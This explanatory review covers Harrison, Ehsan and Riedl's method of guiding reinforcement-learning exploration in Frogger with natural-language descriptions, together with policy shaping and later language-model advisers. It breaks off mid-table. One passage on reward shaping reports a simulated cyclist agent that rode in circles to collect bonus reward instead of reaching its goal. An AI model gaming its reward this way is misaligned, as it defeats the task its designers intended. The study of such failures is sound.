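# Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language: The Work of Brent Harrison, Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl

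## Teaching a learning agent by reward, demonstration and criticism

In 2017 Brent Harrison of the University of Kentucky, with Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed a way to guide a game-playing program with descriptions of actions in ordinary English. The program learns by trial and error, and they wanted teaching given on one map of a game to help it on new maps too. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017) gives the full account, and they presented a three-page version under the same title at a conference on autonomous agents in Stockholm in July 2018 (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2018). In their experiments the program still learned from a scoring rule that the researchers wrote by hand, and the descriptions came from a grammar (a set of sentence-building rules), not from people advising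 it as it played.

### Learning Frogger from reward

The work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, the *agent*, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect a larger total. The environment here is the arcade game Frogger. A frog has to get from the bottom of a grid to the top while obstacles on alternating rows move one square left or right at every time step. The *state* is where the frog stands and what surrounds it at a given moment. The *actions* are up, down, left, right and do nothing. The *reward function* sets the number the agent receives for each action or outcome, and so defines what counts as success. Harrison and colleagues gave +100 for reaching the goal, −10 for dying and −1 for any other move, so a quick crossing earns more than a slow one.

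A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, often given as probabilities. The agent in Frogger builds its policy by Q-learning. For every action in every state it keeps a *Q-value*, a running estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there, and it corrects one of these estimates after each step. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of the field, give the standard rule:

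Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the best Q-value available from there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Suppose all Q-values start at 0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The first time the frog hops on to the goal, the Q-value of "up" from the square below rises to 10. In a later game, the hop that brings the frog to that square earns −1 but leads to a state whose best Q-value is now 10, so the hop's own Q-value rises to 0.8. The goal's value spreads back towards the start in this way, one square at a time. Until the frog first reaches the goal, the agent has only penalties to learn from.

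It therefore matters how the agent goes about *exploration*, trying actions during learning to find out what they lead to. Harrison and colleagues used Boltzmann exploration, which picks each action with probability

Pr_q(a) = e^(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ_b e^(Q(s,b)/T)

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the agent. The temperature T fixes how far the choice follows the current Q-values. Take two actions with Q-values of 50 and 40. At T = 10 the agent picks the better one 73% of the time. At T = 100 the figure drops to 52%, which is close to tossing a coin, and at T = 1 the agent almost never picks the worse one.

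### What teaching costs the teacher

A person who knows the game could spare the agent much of this wandering. People usually teach such agents in one of two ways. In a *demonstration*, the teacher performs the task and the agent learns from the recorded actions. In a *critique*, the teacher watches the agent and judges whether an action it just took was right or wrong.

Demonstrating a task takes skill. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, point out that an elderly or injured person may be unable to demonstrate a task, and that some tasks are unsafe to attempt. The agent also learns only about the situations the teacher encountered, and only as well as the teacher handled them. Giving critique takes less skill but more patience, because the teacher has to watch the agent. According to Harrison and colleagues, a teacher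 may have to give hundreds of judgements before they make any difference to the agent.

In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) measured some of that burden. They had 24 people train two agents by voice in a small rescue game, one by critique and the other by telling it which way to go. The participants spoke about equally often to both, but the critique agent took longer to train and frustrated them more. The agents also differed in how promptly they acted on spoken input, so the result can't be attributed to critique alone.

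The teacher also has to start again with each new map, because a judgement such as "wrong" refers to one action in one state, and a new map has new states. Najar and Chetouani class such a judgement as contextual advice, meaning that part of its meaning comes from the situation in which the teacher gives it. Harrison and colleagues describe human feedback as "tightly coupled with state information" and name this as one of the main limitations of the field.

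### Policy shaping

Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl set out to extend a method that also came from Georgia Tech. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced it in *Policy Shaping* (2013). Their algorithm, Advise, treats a teacher's "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is right, whereas most earlier work had converted this feedback into reward.

Two numbers describe the teacher. L is the probability that the teacher comments on an action at all, and C, the consistency, is the probability that a comment is correct. For each action in each state the algorithm keeps a count Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

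C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This follows from Bayes' rule, assuming that an action is equally likely to be right or wrong before any comment. If the action is right, the teacher labels it "right" with probability C and "wrong" with probability 1 − C. If it is wrong, these probabilities are swapped. Opposite labels cancel when the probabilities are multiplied, so only the difference Δ matters. For a teacher who is correct 80% of the time, two net "right" labels make the probability that the action is right 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Two net "wrong" labels make it about 0.06. With C = 0.55, two net "right" labels raise it to only 0.60, and with C = 0.5 it stays at 0.5 however many comments the teacher makes.

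In their own experiments Griffith and colleagues added the assumption that each state has exactly one right action, so that praise for one action counts against the others. The agent then combines two policies, one from its own experience and one from the critique, by multiplying them and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

Pr(a) = Pr_q(a) Pr_c(a) / Σ_b Pr_q(b) Pr_c(b)

Suppose there are two actions, and the agent's experience so far gives "left" a probability of 0.60 and "up" 0.40. The teacher has approved "up" twice, which gives it 0.94, and has never commented on "left", which gets 0.50. Multiplying the two values for each action gives 0.376 for "up" and 0.30 for "left", so after rescaling the agent goes up 56% of the time. Multiplication is the Bayes-optimal way to combine two sources that are independent of each other given the truth. It also allows for correction, because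 if "up" turns out badly, its probability in the policy learned from experience falls, and so does the product.

The usual alternative is *reward shaping*, which adds extra reward to the environment's own reward to speed up learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes an agent that trains on R + F, the task reward plus the extra term, but is still judged on R. A teacher's "right" might become +1 and "wrong" −1. The agent may learn to collect the extra reward instead of pursuing the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly. Ng and colleagues proved a year later that the best policy stays the same if F is the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one, where each state's score is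 fixed. Occasional and sometimes mistaken human comments do not fit that form.

A second objection to treating comments as reward concerns what people mean by them. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues observe in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) that a teacher whose comments count as reward would have to estimate all the later consequences of an action and put a number on them. Judging the action itself is much easier, and policy shaping requires only this. It also does not change the reward function, which is why Bahrpeyma places methods of this kind outside reward shaping.

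### How well it worked

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on a 5×5 Pac-Man board with one ghost and a 4×4 Frogger board with two cars and two water hazards. A person marked the best action in every state beforehand, and a program acting as the teacher passed on these judgements with the frequency and error rate each experiment required. They compared Advise with three other methods. Reward shaping added the critique to the reward. Action biasing also turned the critique into a number, but used it only to influence the choice of action. Control sharing made the learner take the teacher's preferred action with a certain probability. The scores below give the reward collected over 300 games as a share of the maximum possible, measured against the same learner without a teacher, so a negative score means the learner did worse with the teacher.

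| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always given, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Given 10% of the time, always correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Always given, 55% correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
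| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Given half the time, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Advise came first in six of the eight cases. Action biasing beat it in Frogger when feedback was rare, though by much less than the spread of the results, and more clearly in Pac-Man with moderate feedback, where reward shaping also beat it. In Pac-Man with rare feedback, Advise came first only because the other methods made the learner worse. It is more impressive that Advise never did noticeably worse than the unaided learner.

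The comparison somewhat favours Advise, because it received the true value of C while the rival methods kept settings that the researchers had tuned for perfect feedback. When Griffith and colleagues gave Advise too low a value, 0.55 for a teacher who was correct 80% of the time, most of the benefit disappeared. Overestimating C helped on these boards, though they warn that it can lead to a poor policy where feedback is scarce.

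To compare human teachers with a simulated one, Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to judge Pac-Man's moves in recorded games, then trained agents on the judgements with C set at 0.7. On one board, the agents averaged 426 points over 1,000 games without a teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers. On the other board, they averaged 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher had learned a single winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, whereas people accepted any sensible move. The volunteers also stayed silent about 30% of the time, and the agents did better when silence counted as approval. This is good evidence that the method tolerates human critique, at least from people who judge recordings and don't have to correct an agent that keeps repeating its mistakes.

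Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address three other weaknesses of the algorithm: C must be known in advance, only one teacher is allowed, and a lot of feedback is needed. Their version estimates the reliability of several teachers as it learns, and requests feedback only on the actions the agent is most uncertain about. Like the original, it adds human judgement to a reward that the environment already supplies, whereas the now common practice is to learn the reward itself from people's choices between two stretches of behaviour.

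The dependence on particular states remains because Δ in the formula is a count for one action in one state. If no teacher has commented on a state, Δ is 0 for every action there, so every action gets the same probability and the multiplication leaves the agent's own policy unchanged. When Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a 6×6 board with four cars, their simulated teacher had to cover 33,360 states.

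### Explanations in Mario

People explain a game to one another with remarks like "jump on enemies" rather than state by state. Krening and colleagues, including Harrison and Riedl, tried to use such remarks in a version of Mario Bros. Five participants played the game and then explained it aloud, first freely and then when prompted for one action per object. None of them mentioned a distance or a speed.

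The researchers first had to separate advice about what to do from warnings about what to avoid. They used sentiment analysis, software that sorts text into positive and negative, trained on film reviews. They counted positive and neutral sentences as advice and negative ones as warnings. This worked badly on its own, sorting only 56% of the free explanations and 50% of the prompted ones correctly, because the game's vocabulary sounds negative. For example, a sentence about holes in the ground that Mario should jump over was classified as negative. The researchers then split each negative sentence into clauses and reclassified the sentence as advice if at least half its clauses were positive or neutral. Accuracy rose to 83% for the free explanations and 86% for the prompted ones, or roughly 85% overall.

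Next they tied each piece of advice to an object rather than a state. If the advice for coins is to jump right, the agent does so the first 25 times it meets a coin in a given position, and another 25 times when it meets one in a different position. After that it follows the Q-values it has learned, so the effect of bad advice wears off. After 400 rounds of training, an agent with the best participant's advice fell into about 16% of the chasms it met, against 34% for agents with no advice or deliberately harmful advice.

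The group trained these agents on a third exercise, a survey, rather than on the spoken explanations. Participants picked an action for each object from a printed list, so nobody had to work out which object or button a word referred to. The sentiment filter and the learning agent each worked, but no experiment combined them to train an agent from speech. The prompted explanations would have been poor training data anyway, because nearly all of them recommended little besides jumping.

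The approach also required detailed information about the game. The software had to supply the type of every nearby object and its position relative to Mario, and each class of object had its own reward signal. Another game might not provide this information. Harrison and colleagues gave this as their reason for seeking a different approach. Their language-based critique policy instead learns the link between sentences and situations from paired examples.

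## How written descriptions become a guide to exploration

In Harrison and colleagues' procedure, the paired examples come from a person who plays on one map and describes each move in a sentence. The software stores each sentence with the action and the state in which the person took it. For a move up while an obstacle approaches from the side, their sample description is "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me". The person finishes before the agent starts learning, so nobody has to watch the agent learn. Single moves with descriptions are enough, so the person doesn't have to play a whole game.

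### From players' remarks to a grammar

In the Frogger experiments, programs supplied the moves and a grammar generated the sentences. The technique for building the grammar came from companion work on explanation. In *Rationalization*, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017) wanted a game-playing agent to explain its moves as a human player would. They recruited 12 people online from Asia, Europe and North America, and had each play the same level of Frogger while thinking aloud. A transcription service transcribed the recordings. The players then picked out the important remarks in their own transcripts and matched each one to an action and a stage of the game, such as the starting row or the rows with cars. This gave 225 actions paired with explanations.

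The researchers grouped these explanations by theme and wrote a grammar from the groups. Each rule covers one kind of event, which the software recognises from the state before the move, the action, and the state after it. A single rule can produce many differently worded sentences. The wording therefore comes from real players, but a program matches the sentences to moves. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) described this language as synthetic and trained their model on players' own explanations instead.

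For their work on guiding exploration, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl built a grammar by the same technique but reversed the rationalization network's direction of translation. The guidance network takes in words and produces a state and an action.

The earlier network had mixed success on unfamiliar maps. After training on a map with few obstacles, it chose the right kind of sentence for 78% of the test situations from that map, but for only 12% and 16% of those from two denser maps. Networks trained on the denser maps did better on unfamiliar maps, choosing correctly in 44% to 73% of situations. Harrison and colleagues attributed the difference to the sparse map having too few obstacles to learn from.

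### Training the network to reconstruct a situation

The rationalization network received the whole map. For the guidance network, Harrison and colleagues reduced the state to a 3×3 block of squares around the frog, to stop the network from linking words to distant parts of the map that had nothing to do with the move. The block also makes a car next to the frog look the same on any map. But it leaves out some relevant squares. For example, it doesn't include a car two squares to the left, which would collide with the frog if the frog stepped left while the car moved right.

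The guidance network is an *encoder-decoder network*, a neural network that reads one sequence and produces another, as in machine translation. The encoder reads the sentence word by word and condenses it into a fixed-length list of numbers. The decoder starts from that list and produces the contents of the squares and the action, one symbol at a time. An attention mechanism lets the decoder also use individual words from the sentence, so it doesn't depend entirely on the list. The encoder and decoder are both recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one symbol to the next, and each has two layers of 300 units.

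During training, the network receives a sentence and reconstructs the state and action it describes. Over 100 passes through the examples, training makes the correct reconstruction more probable. Sentences about dodging something at the side accompany many different 3×3 blocks, all with an obstacle beside the frog. If the network learns this pattern, it can give a sensible probability to a combination of squares and action that never occurred in training. The trained model is the *language-based critique policy*, which turns descriptions in words into action probabilities for any state.

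### Finding a sentence for a new state

On a new map, nobody provides descriptions, so the algorithm looks for advice among the sentences it already has. The network only runs from sentences to states, so the algorithm has to test each stored sentence against the agent's current state. For every sentence and each of the five actions, it computes the log probability that the network, given that sentence, would reconstruct the current state together with that action. This score is always zero or below, and closer to zero for a better match. The sentence with the highest score for any one action becomes the advice for this state.

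This favours specific sentences. For any given sentence, the probabilities of all possible situations add up to one, so a vague remark that fits a hundred situations can't score highly in any of them.

In the short conference version, Harrison and colleagues describe the choice slightly differently, as picking the sentence that best describes the current state, whatever the action. The two rules can select different sentences. Suppose one sentence gives the current state a probability of 0.3 but divides it evenly between two actions, so its best combination of state and action scores 0.15. Another gives the state a probability of only 0.2 but puts 90% of that on a single action, so its best combination scores 0.18. The conference rule selects the first sentence, while the full version selects the second, which gives more definite advice but describes the state less well.

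The search also takes a lot of computation. With well over a thousand stored sentences and five actions, the program must calculate more than 5,000 scores for each new state. In Frogger, it could avoid much of this work by storing the result for every 3×3 block it has already encountered, because the trained network no longer changes. With a larger view or a screen of pixels, exact repeats would be rare, so storing results would save little work.

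Choosing the right sentence proved a harder problem than the computation the search required. In *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, a follow-up from Harrison's group, Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021) say a weakness of the original method is that it is difficult to determine which advice applies to a state. They replaced the search with a second network that takes the game screen as input and generates new advice for it, much as image-captioning software generates a description of a photograph.

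### From scores to a choice of action

Once the algorithm has picked a sentence i, it turns the scores of the five actions into probabilities:

Pr_lc(a) = e^(Pr_l(s,a,i)/τ) / Σ_b e^(Pr_l(s,b,i)/τ)

Here Pr_l(s,a,i) is the log score of action a in state s, given the sentence. The formula has the same form as Boltzmann exploration, with log scores in place of Q-values. The *advice temperature* τ sets how strongly the advice counts, from strongly when τ is low to hardly at all when it is high. Harrison and colleagues also use τ for the exploration temperature, which is a separate setting.

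Each log score is the sum of two parts, one for how well the sentence fits the state and one for how well the action fits the sentence in that state. The first part is the same for all five actions, so it cancels when the scores are converted to probabilities. The search always returns a sentence, and even if the best one describes the situation badly, the resulting advice can still strongly favor one action.

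The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those of its own policy and rescales the results, as in ordinary policy shaping, except that Pr_lc replaces the teacher's critique.

In an invented example, the chosen sentence gives "up" a log score of −1, "left" and "right" −2, and "down" and "stay" −3. The agent's experience so far gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and every other action 0.1. The table shows the resulting choice for a low and a high advice temperature, with rounded figures.

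| Action | Log score | Agent's own policy | Advice, τ = 0.5 | Combined, τ = 0.5 | Advice, τ = 5 | Combined, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | −1 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Left | −2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Right | −2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Down | −3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Stay | −3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

At τ = 0.5 the advice makes "up" about 7.4 times as likely as "left" (e², because the scores differ by 1 and the formula divides by 0.5). The agent's own policy makes "left" six times as likely as "up", so "up" is slightly more likely when the two are combined. At τ = 5 the advice favours "up" by a factor of only 1.2, so "left" is more likely. The two actions are equally likely at a τ of about 0.56.

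### Handing over to experience

In the original form of policy shaping, a teacher can keep commenting as the agent learns, which improves the critique policy. The language-based critique policy does not change after training, so an agent that always gave it full weight could keep following bad advice indefinitely. Harrison and colleagues therefore start with a small τ and raise it as the agent learns.

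At the start, all the agent's Q-values are equal, so its own policy gives each of the five actions a probability of 0.2, and only the advice makes some actions more likely than others. In the example, the agent would go up 76% of the time at τ = 0.5. As the Q-values begin to differ, the agent's policy favors some actions more strongly, while the rising τ evens out the advice's probabilities until the advice hardly affects the choice.

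A schedule of this kind weakens good advice in a difficult spot as fast as it weakens bad advice elsewhere. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, tried an alternative in a small grid puzzle where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The advice came from a language model they had trained to name the best action from a written description of the state, which it did correctly about 90% of the time. They ran the model repeatedly on each description, switching off random parts of the network each time, and averaged the results. The more evenly the average was spread over the actions, the less weight the agent gave the advice. Over 3,040 games, this agent collected 45% more reward than one for which the weight of the advice fell steadily from full to zero.

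Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap in the same puzzle. Their agent reached the goal in 7.2 steps on average, compared with 15.8 with a fixed schedule, but it required eight passes through the language model for every action.

Both comparisons used a single random seed. Both also favour the new method because it let the adviser keep control to the end wherever it was confident, while the fixed schedule gradually reduced the adviser's control. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how badly the agent played alone. These systems also average the two policies rather than multiplying them. The results give good reason to doubt that a fixed schedule is the best choice, but they don't show how much Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl's agent lost by using one.

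### What the advice can and cannot change

The method uses the advice only to choose the agent's next action. The rule that updates the Q-values uses the best Q-value in the next state, whatever action the advice recommends there. If following a sentence of advice gets the frog hit by a car, the agent records −10 for that move, just as it would after a random step.

This separation depends on the learning method. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) points out that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, require the agent's actions to come from the policy it is learning. An outside adviser breaks that condition unless the algorithm accounts for the advice. Q-learning, by contrast, can learn from actions chosen by anyone. In *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, Regehr and Ayoub (2021) prove that the Q-values approach their correct values if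 the agent keeps a separate value for every action in every state, tries each of these pairs infinitely often, and reduces its learning rate in a suitable way. As long as these conditions hold, the way the agent selects actions doesn't affect the result.

Bad advice should then mainly slow learning. The delay can be long, because an agent steered towards some actions tries others less often. In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, Szepesvari derived an upper limit on the error remaining after t steps. When the discount factor γ is high, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(R(1−γ)), where R is the frequency of the least-visited state-action pair divided by that of the most-visited. At γ = 0.9 and with perfectly even visits, halving the limit takes about a thousand times as many steps. If the rarest pair comes up half as often as the most common, it takes about a million times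 as many. Agents usually learn much faster than this worst-case guarantee implies, but the guarantee weakens as exploration becomes more uneven.

A low advice temperature can make exploration very lopsided. If a wrong action scores 5 points higher than the right one, then at τ = 0.5 the advice weights the wrong action about 22,000 times as heavily. The right action keeps a probability above zero, as the proof requires, but the agent might hardly ever try it in a training run of a few thousand games. τ has to rise early enough for the agent to have time to correct the mistake.

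Experiments with other agents partly support this. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) let an agent follow written rules for 25% of its actions at first, falling to 2.5% after a fifth of the training. They compared poor, good and very good rules. On two easy tasks, all three agents ended at about the same level. On a longer task with a key, a door and a box, the agent with poor rules levelled off near a score of 0.1 while the others kept improving. However, an agent without any advice stayed close to zero for most of training on that task, so even the poor rules helped slightly. Kadkol and Wong also pre-trained the Q-values on games played by the rules, so bad advice could affect the agent through its initial Q-values as well as its choice of actions. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl's method does not pre-train Q-values in this way.

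Advice can also harm an agent that needs no help. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learned to play the video game Kangaroo almost perfectly by itself. It learned markedly worse once the researchers added the rule that it should always go up when on a ladder. The rule sounds harmless, and a sentence of advice for Frogger could easily contain something similar.

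The descriptions don't change the agent's goal, which Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl fixed in their hand-written reward function. A description can lead the agent to a good route sooner, but only the rewards along a route make it good. This is true even if the reward function leaves something out. If the descriptions steered the frog around a flower bed that has no effect on the reward, for example, the frog would avoid the flowers at first but go back to the shortest way across as τ rose.

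## What the Frogger experiments show and leave untested

Harrison and colleagues took all their teaching examples from one Frogger map and tested the agents on three others to see whether the descriptions help on new maps. Each space in the test maps had a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of containing an obstacle. Under the game's reward function, a frog that crosses in twelve moves scores 89, and one that dies on its fifth move scores −14.

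To collect the examples, they trained 1,000 reinforcement learning agents to move forward one row while dodging obstacles. They kept the task short so the examples wouldn't include tricks that work only on the training map. The grammar then generated a sentence for each move.

Real people would sometimes describe a move wrongly. To control how often this happened, the researchers used two simulated teachers. One chose the right grammar rule 80% of the time and produced 1,433 examples. The other chose it 60% of the time and produced 1,497. So roughly 290 sentences in the first set and 600 in the second came from the wrong rule.

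Four agents then learned each test map. Two used language-based critique policies, one from each teacher. A third used plain Q-learning. The fourth, the *observation-based critique agent*, received the example actions without the words describing them, and treated each action as a "right" label in ordinary policy shaping. The agents played 5,000 games in a version where every action worked, and 25,000 in a version where actions failed 20% of the time. The researchers tested each agent's policy every 100 games and averaged the scores over 100 runs.

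### What the learning curves show

Both language agents learned faster than the two comparison agents. On the 50% map with failing actions, only the language agents converged, meaning their scores had levelled off by the end of the 25,000 games.

Surprisingly, the agent with the 60% accurate teacher beat the one with the 80% accurate teacher on two of the maps. Harrison and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, though this is only a guess. The network may have learned the more accurate examples too closely, while the extra errors in the less accurate set forced it to learn broader patterns.

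The researchers published learning curves but no table of scores, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was. They tried several starting values and schedules for the advice temperature τ and plotted the most successful ones. They did the same for the observation-based agent, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But someone with a new map wouldn't know the best schedule in advance, and might benefit less from the advice than the curves suggest.

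A human teacher would also need about four hours to speak 1,433 descriptions at ten seconds each, but would only have to do this once for all the maps.

### Three accounts of the experiment

The design above comes from the September 2017 version of the paper. An earlier version from July reports a different experiment, and the 2018 conference abstract describes the teachers differently.

| | July 2017 | September 2017 | Conference abstract, 2018 |
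|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | One perfect; one whose moves go off course 20% of the time | Right grammar rule 80% or 60% of the time | 60% or 80% chance of "incorrect feedback" |
| Agents compared | Three | Four | Four |
| Curves shown for | Reliable and failing actions | Reliable and failing actions | Failing actions only |
| 25% map with failing actions | Language agent barely ahead of observation-based agent | Both language agents ahead | Both language agents ahead |

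In July the imperfect teacher made mistakes in its moves, and the grammar described those moves without deliberate errors. Both the language agent and the observation-based agent learned from the flawed moves. With this teacher, the language agent lost nearly all of its advantage on the 25% map. When actions were reliable, it reached a reasonable policy sooner, but the two agents converged at about the same time. When actions could fail, it converged only slightly earlier. Harrison and colleagues suggested that the flawed examples and the small number of obstacles had together produced a poor critique policy for that map.

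In the September version, the mistakes were in the sentences, which the observation-based agent never received, so they couldn't mislead it. This makes the language agents' lead there more impressive, but it also means the two versions test different weaknesses. A person teaching the agent would probably make both kinds of mistake, and neither version combines them.

The conference abstract by Harrison and colleagues contradicts the September text by saying that the teacher had a 60% or 80% chance of giving *incorrect* feedback. If so, the "60%" teacher was the more accurate of the two, and its success on two maps needs no explanation. The September version is more credible because it describes how the teachers chose grammar rules and offers overfitting as the reason for a result that the researchers evidently did not expect. The percentages in the abstract are probably the chances of correct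 feedback.

### Did the words help?

Harrison and colleagues concluded that language descriptions help agents generalize to new maps. Their evidence is the performance gap between the language agents and the observation-based agent, but these agents differ in more than their use of language.

The language agents also had a neural network, which can apply what it learned from one state to similar states, while the observation-based agent could use an example only when exactly the same state recurred. In the July version, every agent saw the game as the 3×3 block around the frog. If each of the eight surrounding squares were either free or blocked, there would be 256 possible blocks, and different kinds of obstacle would add more. Some blocks that are common on a crowded map might never occur in the examples. The language agent's lead in July was greatest on the 75% map, as one would expect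 if the observation-based agent lacked matching examples there.

The researchers could have separated the two explanations by training a network on the same examples without the sentences, so that it predicted the action directly from the 3×3 block. They report no such test. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because a network trained without the sentences might have done just as well.

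A second useful test would replace every sentence with the number of the grammar rule that produced it. Each rule covers one kind of event, so the numbers alone would still group related situations for the network. If numbers worked as well as sentences, the benefit would come from this grouping rather than from the wording.

The words may have mattered little. Each symbol the decoder produces depends on the ones before it, so if the action comes last, the decoder can learn to predict it from the squares and make little use of the sentence. That would explain why a teacher who used the wrong rule 40% of the time could do as well as a more accurate one, or better. Overfitting could also explain this, and the published results aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

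Harrison and colleagues name three other limits. People's language varies much more than the sentences the grammar produces. Frogger has separate squares and moves, and in a continuous environment it would be harder to tell which state or action a remark describes. All the training and test maps are from Frogger, so it is unclear whether descriptions from one game would help in another.

### Explanations written by people

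Four years later, Tasrin and colleagues tried the idea with language written by people. They used 1,935 explanations of Frogger moves that workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had written for Ehsan and colleagues' earlier study. They trained the advice networks on 1,741 explanations and used the rest for tuning. Their agent saw the screen as pixels. Their version of Frogger had eight rows to cross, and a tunnel in the middle row blocked the frog's way.

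Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl tried two reward functions. The dense one gave +400 for reaching the goal and smaller rewards along the way, such as +10 for reaching certain rows for the first time and +100 for getting past the tunnel. The sparse one gave only +400 for the goal and −20 for dying. Training lasted 10,500 games, and they reduced the advice's influence in steps until it had none after about game 6,000.

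With dense rewards, the advised agent quickly learned a decent policy. The same agent without advice struggled for the first 3,000 games and needed many more games to catch up. The difference was greater with sparse rewards. The unadvised agent learned to do nothing, because moving usually led to a penalty. The advised agent learned to reach the goal and continued to do so after the advice stopped.

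Tasrin and colleagues' results are better evidence than the grammar experiments that people's explanations can be used to train a helpful adviser, but not that the words themselves help. Tasrin and colleagues compared their advised agent only with an agent that had no advice. They did not compare it with ordinary policy shaping, the original language-based method, or an agent whose adviser was trained on the same moves without the explanations. They also report no test on an unfamiliar map, which had been the purpose of the earlier work.

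A control adviser that saw only the screen would have been especially informative, because the network that chooses the advised action receives both the generated sentence and the screen it was generated from. The sentence therefore adds no information about the current situation. Generating it could still make the adviser easier to train, but only a comparison with that control would show this.

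The researchers also removed some of the explanations' content before training by deleting stop words, common words that language software often discards. They don't say which list they used, but standard English lists include "not", "up" and "down", which are important in Frogger. One piece of generated advice reads "moved left get better position next move forward get around tunnel".

### The teacher's experience

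A learning curve doesn't show what an agent is like to teach. Harrison and colleagues' simulated teachers could not feel frustration, and the Mechanical Turk workers never saw the agent that learned from their explanations. In the study of 24 people described earlier, Krening and Feigh measured the teacher's experience along with the agent's reward. After training each agent, participants rated it from 0 to 10 on qualities such as frustration, intelligence and how clearly it used their instructions. The agent that followed spoken directions was rated better than the policy-shaping agent on every quality, and it also earned more reward.

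When participants explained their frustration, they mentioned feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices, and waiting for it to act on what they had said. They did not mention training time or reward, so a method could do well on the measures in the Frogger experiments and still be unpleasant to use.

Results with simulated teachers were also misleading about performance. In one simulation, the teacher gave a direction 20% of the time and the agent followed it for five steps. This agent eventually did worse than one that followed each direction for a single step, because it kept walking into walls and the simulated teacher, unlike a person, rarely corrected it. With two well-chosen directions, "down" and then "right", an agent with the same five-step setting completed the task in ten steps from the first game.

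Krening and Feigh object that an agent that keeps learning from reward may follow its teacher at first and later abandon the instructions, leaving the teacher feeling ignored. This objection applies directly to advice that fades. Their own agent keeps the latest instruction for each state until the person replaces it. This let a teacher send it around a radiation leak in 12 steps, for a reward of 100, although the 10-step route beside the leak earned 102. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl's agent would probably end up taking the shorter route.

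### Language models as advisers

A large language model can now generate advice for a new map without a human teacher or a grammar. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) gave a model a text map of the agent's surroundings, along with the agent's recent actions and task. Every five or ten steps, the model suggested an action, which the agent received as an extra part of its observation. The agent could ignore these suggestions and learned from reward when to follow them, which is also how the method handles wrong suggestions.

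The researchers checked 30 hints by hand and found that 73% named the best action. They tested the agent on three tasks from BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions. On the hardest, picking up an object identified by its location, hints every five steps raised the success rate from 17.2% to 29.5%. Perfect hints from a planning program raised it to 42.1%, so the model's mistakes lowered the success rate even though the agent could ignore the hints. With hints every ten steps, the success rate was only 18.9%.

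Part of the gain may have come from information that the unaided agent lacked. In the main comparison, the language model received the instruction but the learning agent did not, so a hint could reveal which object to fetch. When the researchers gave the instruction to both the aided and unaided agents, hints raised the success rate by much less, from 15.9% to 20.4%.

Following every suggestion can make an agent perform worse. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) compared agents that never asked for advice, asked at almost every step, or asked only when they expected the answer to be worth its cost. They used two small language models, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and repeated each 60-game experiment with 20 random seeds.

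| BabyAI task | Policy for asking | Average return | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | Never | 0.093 | 0 |
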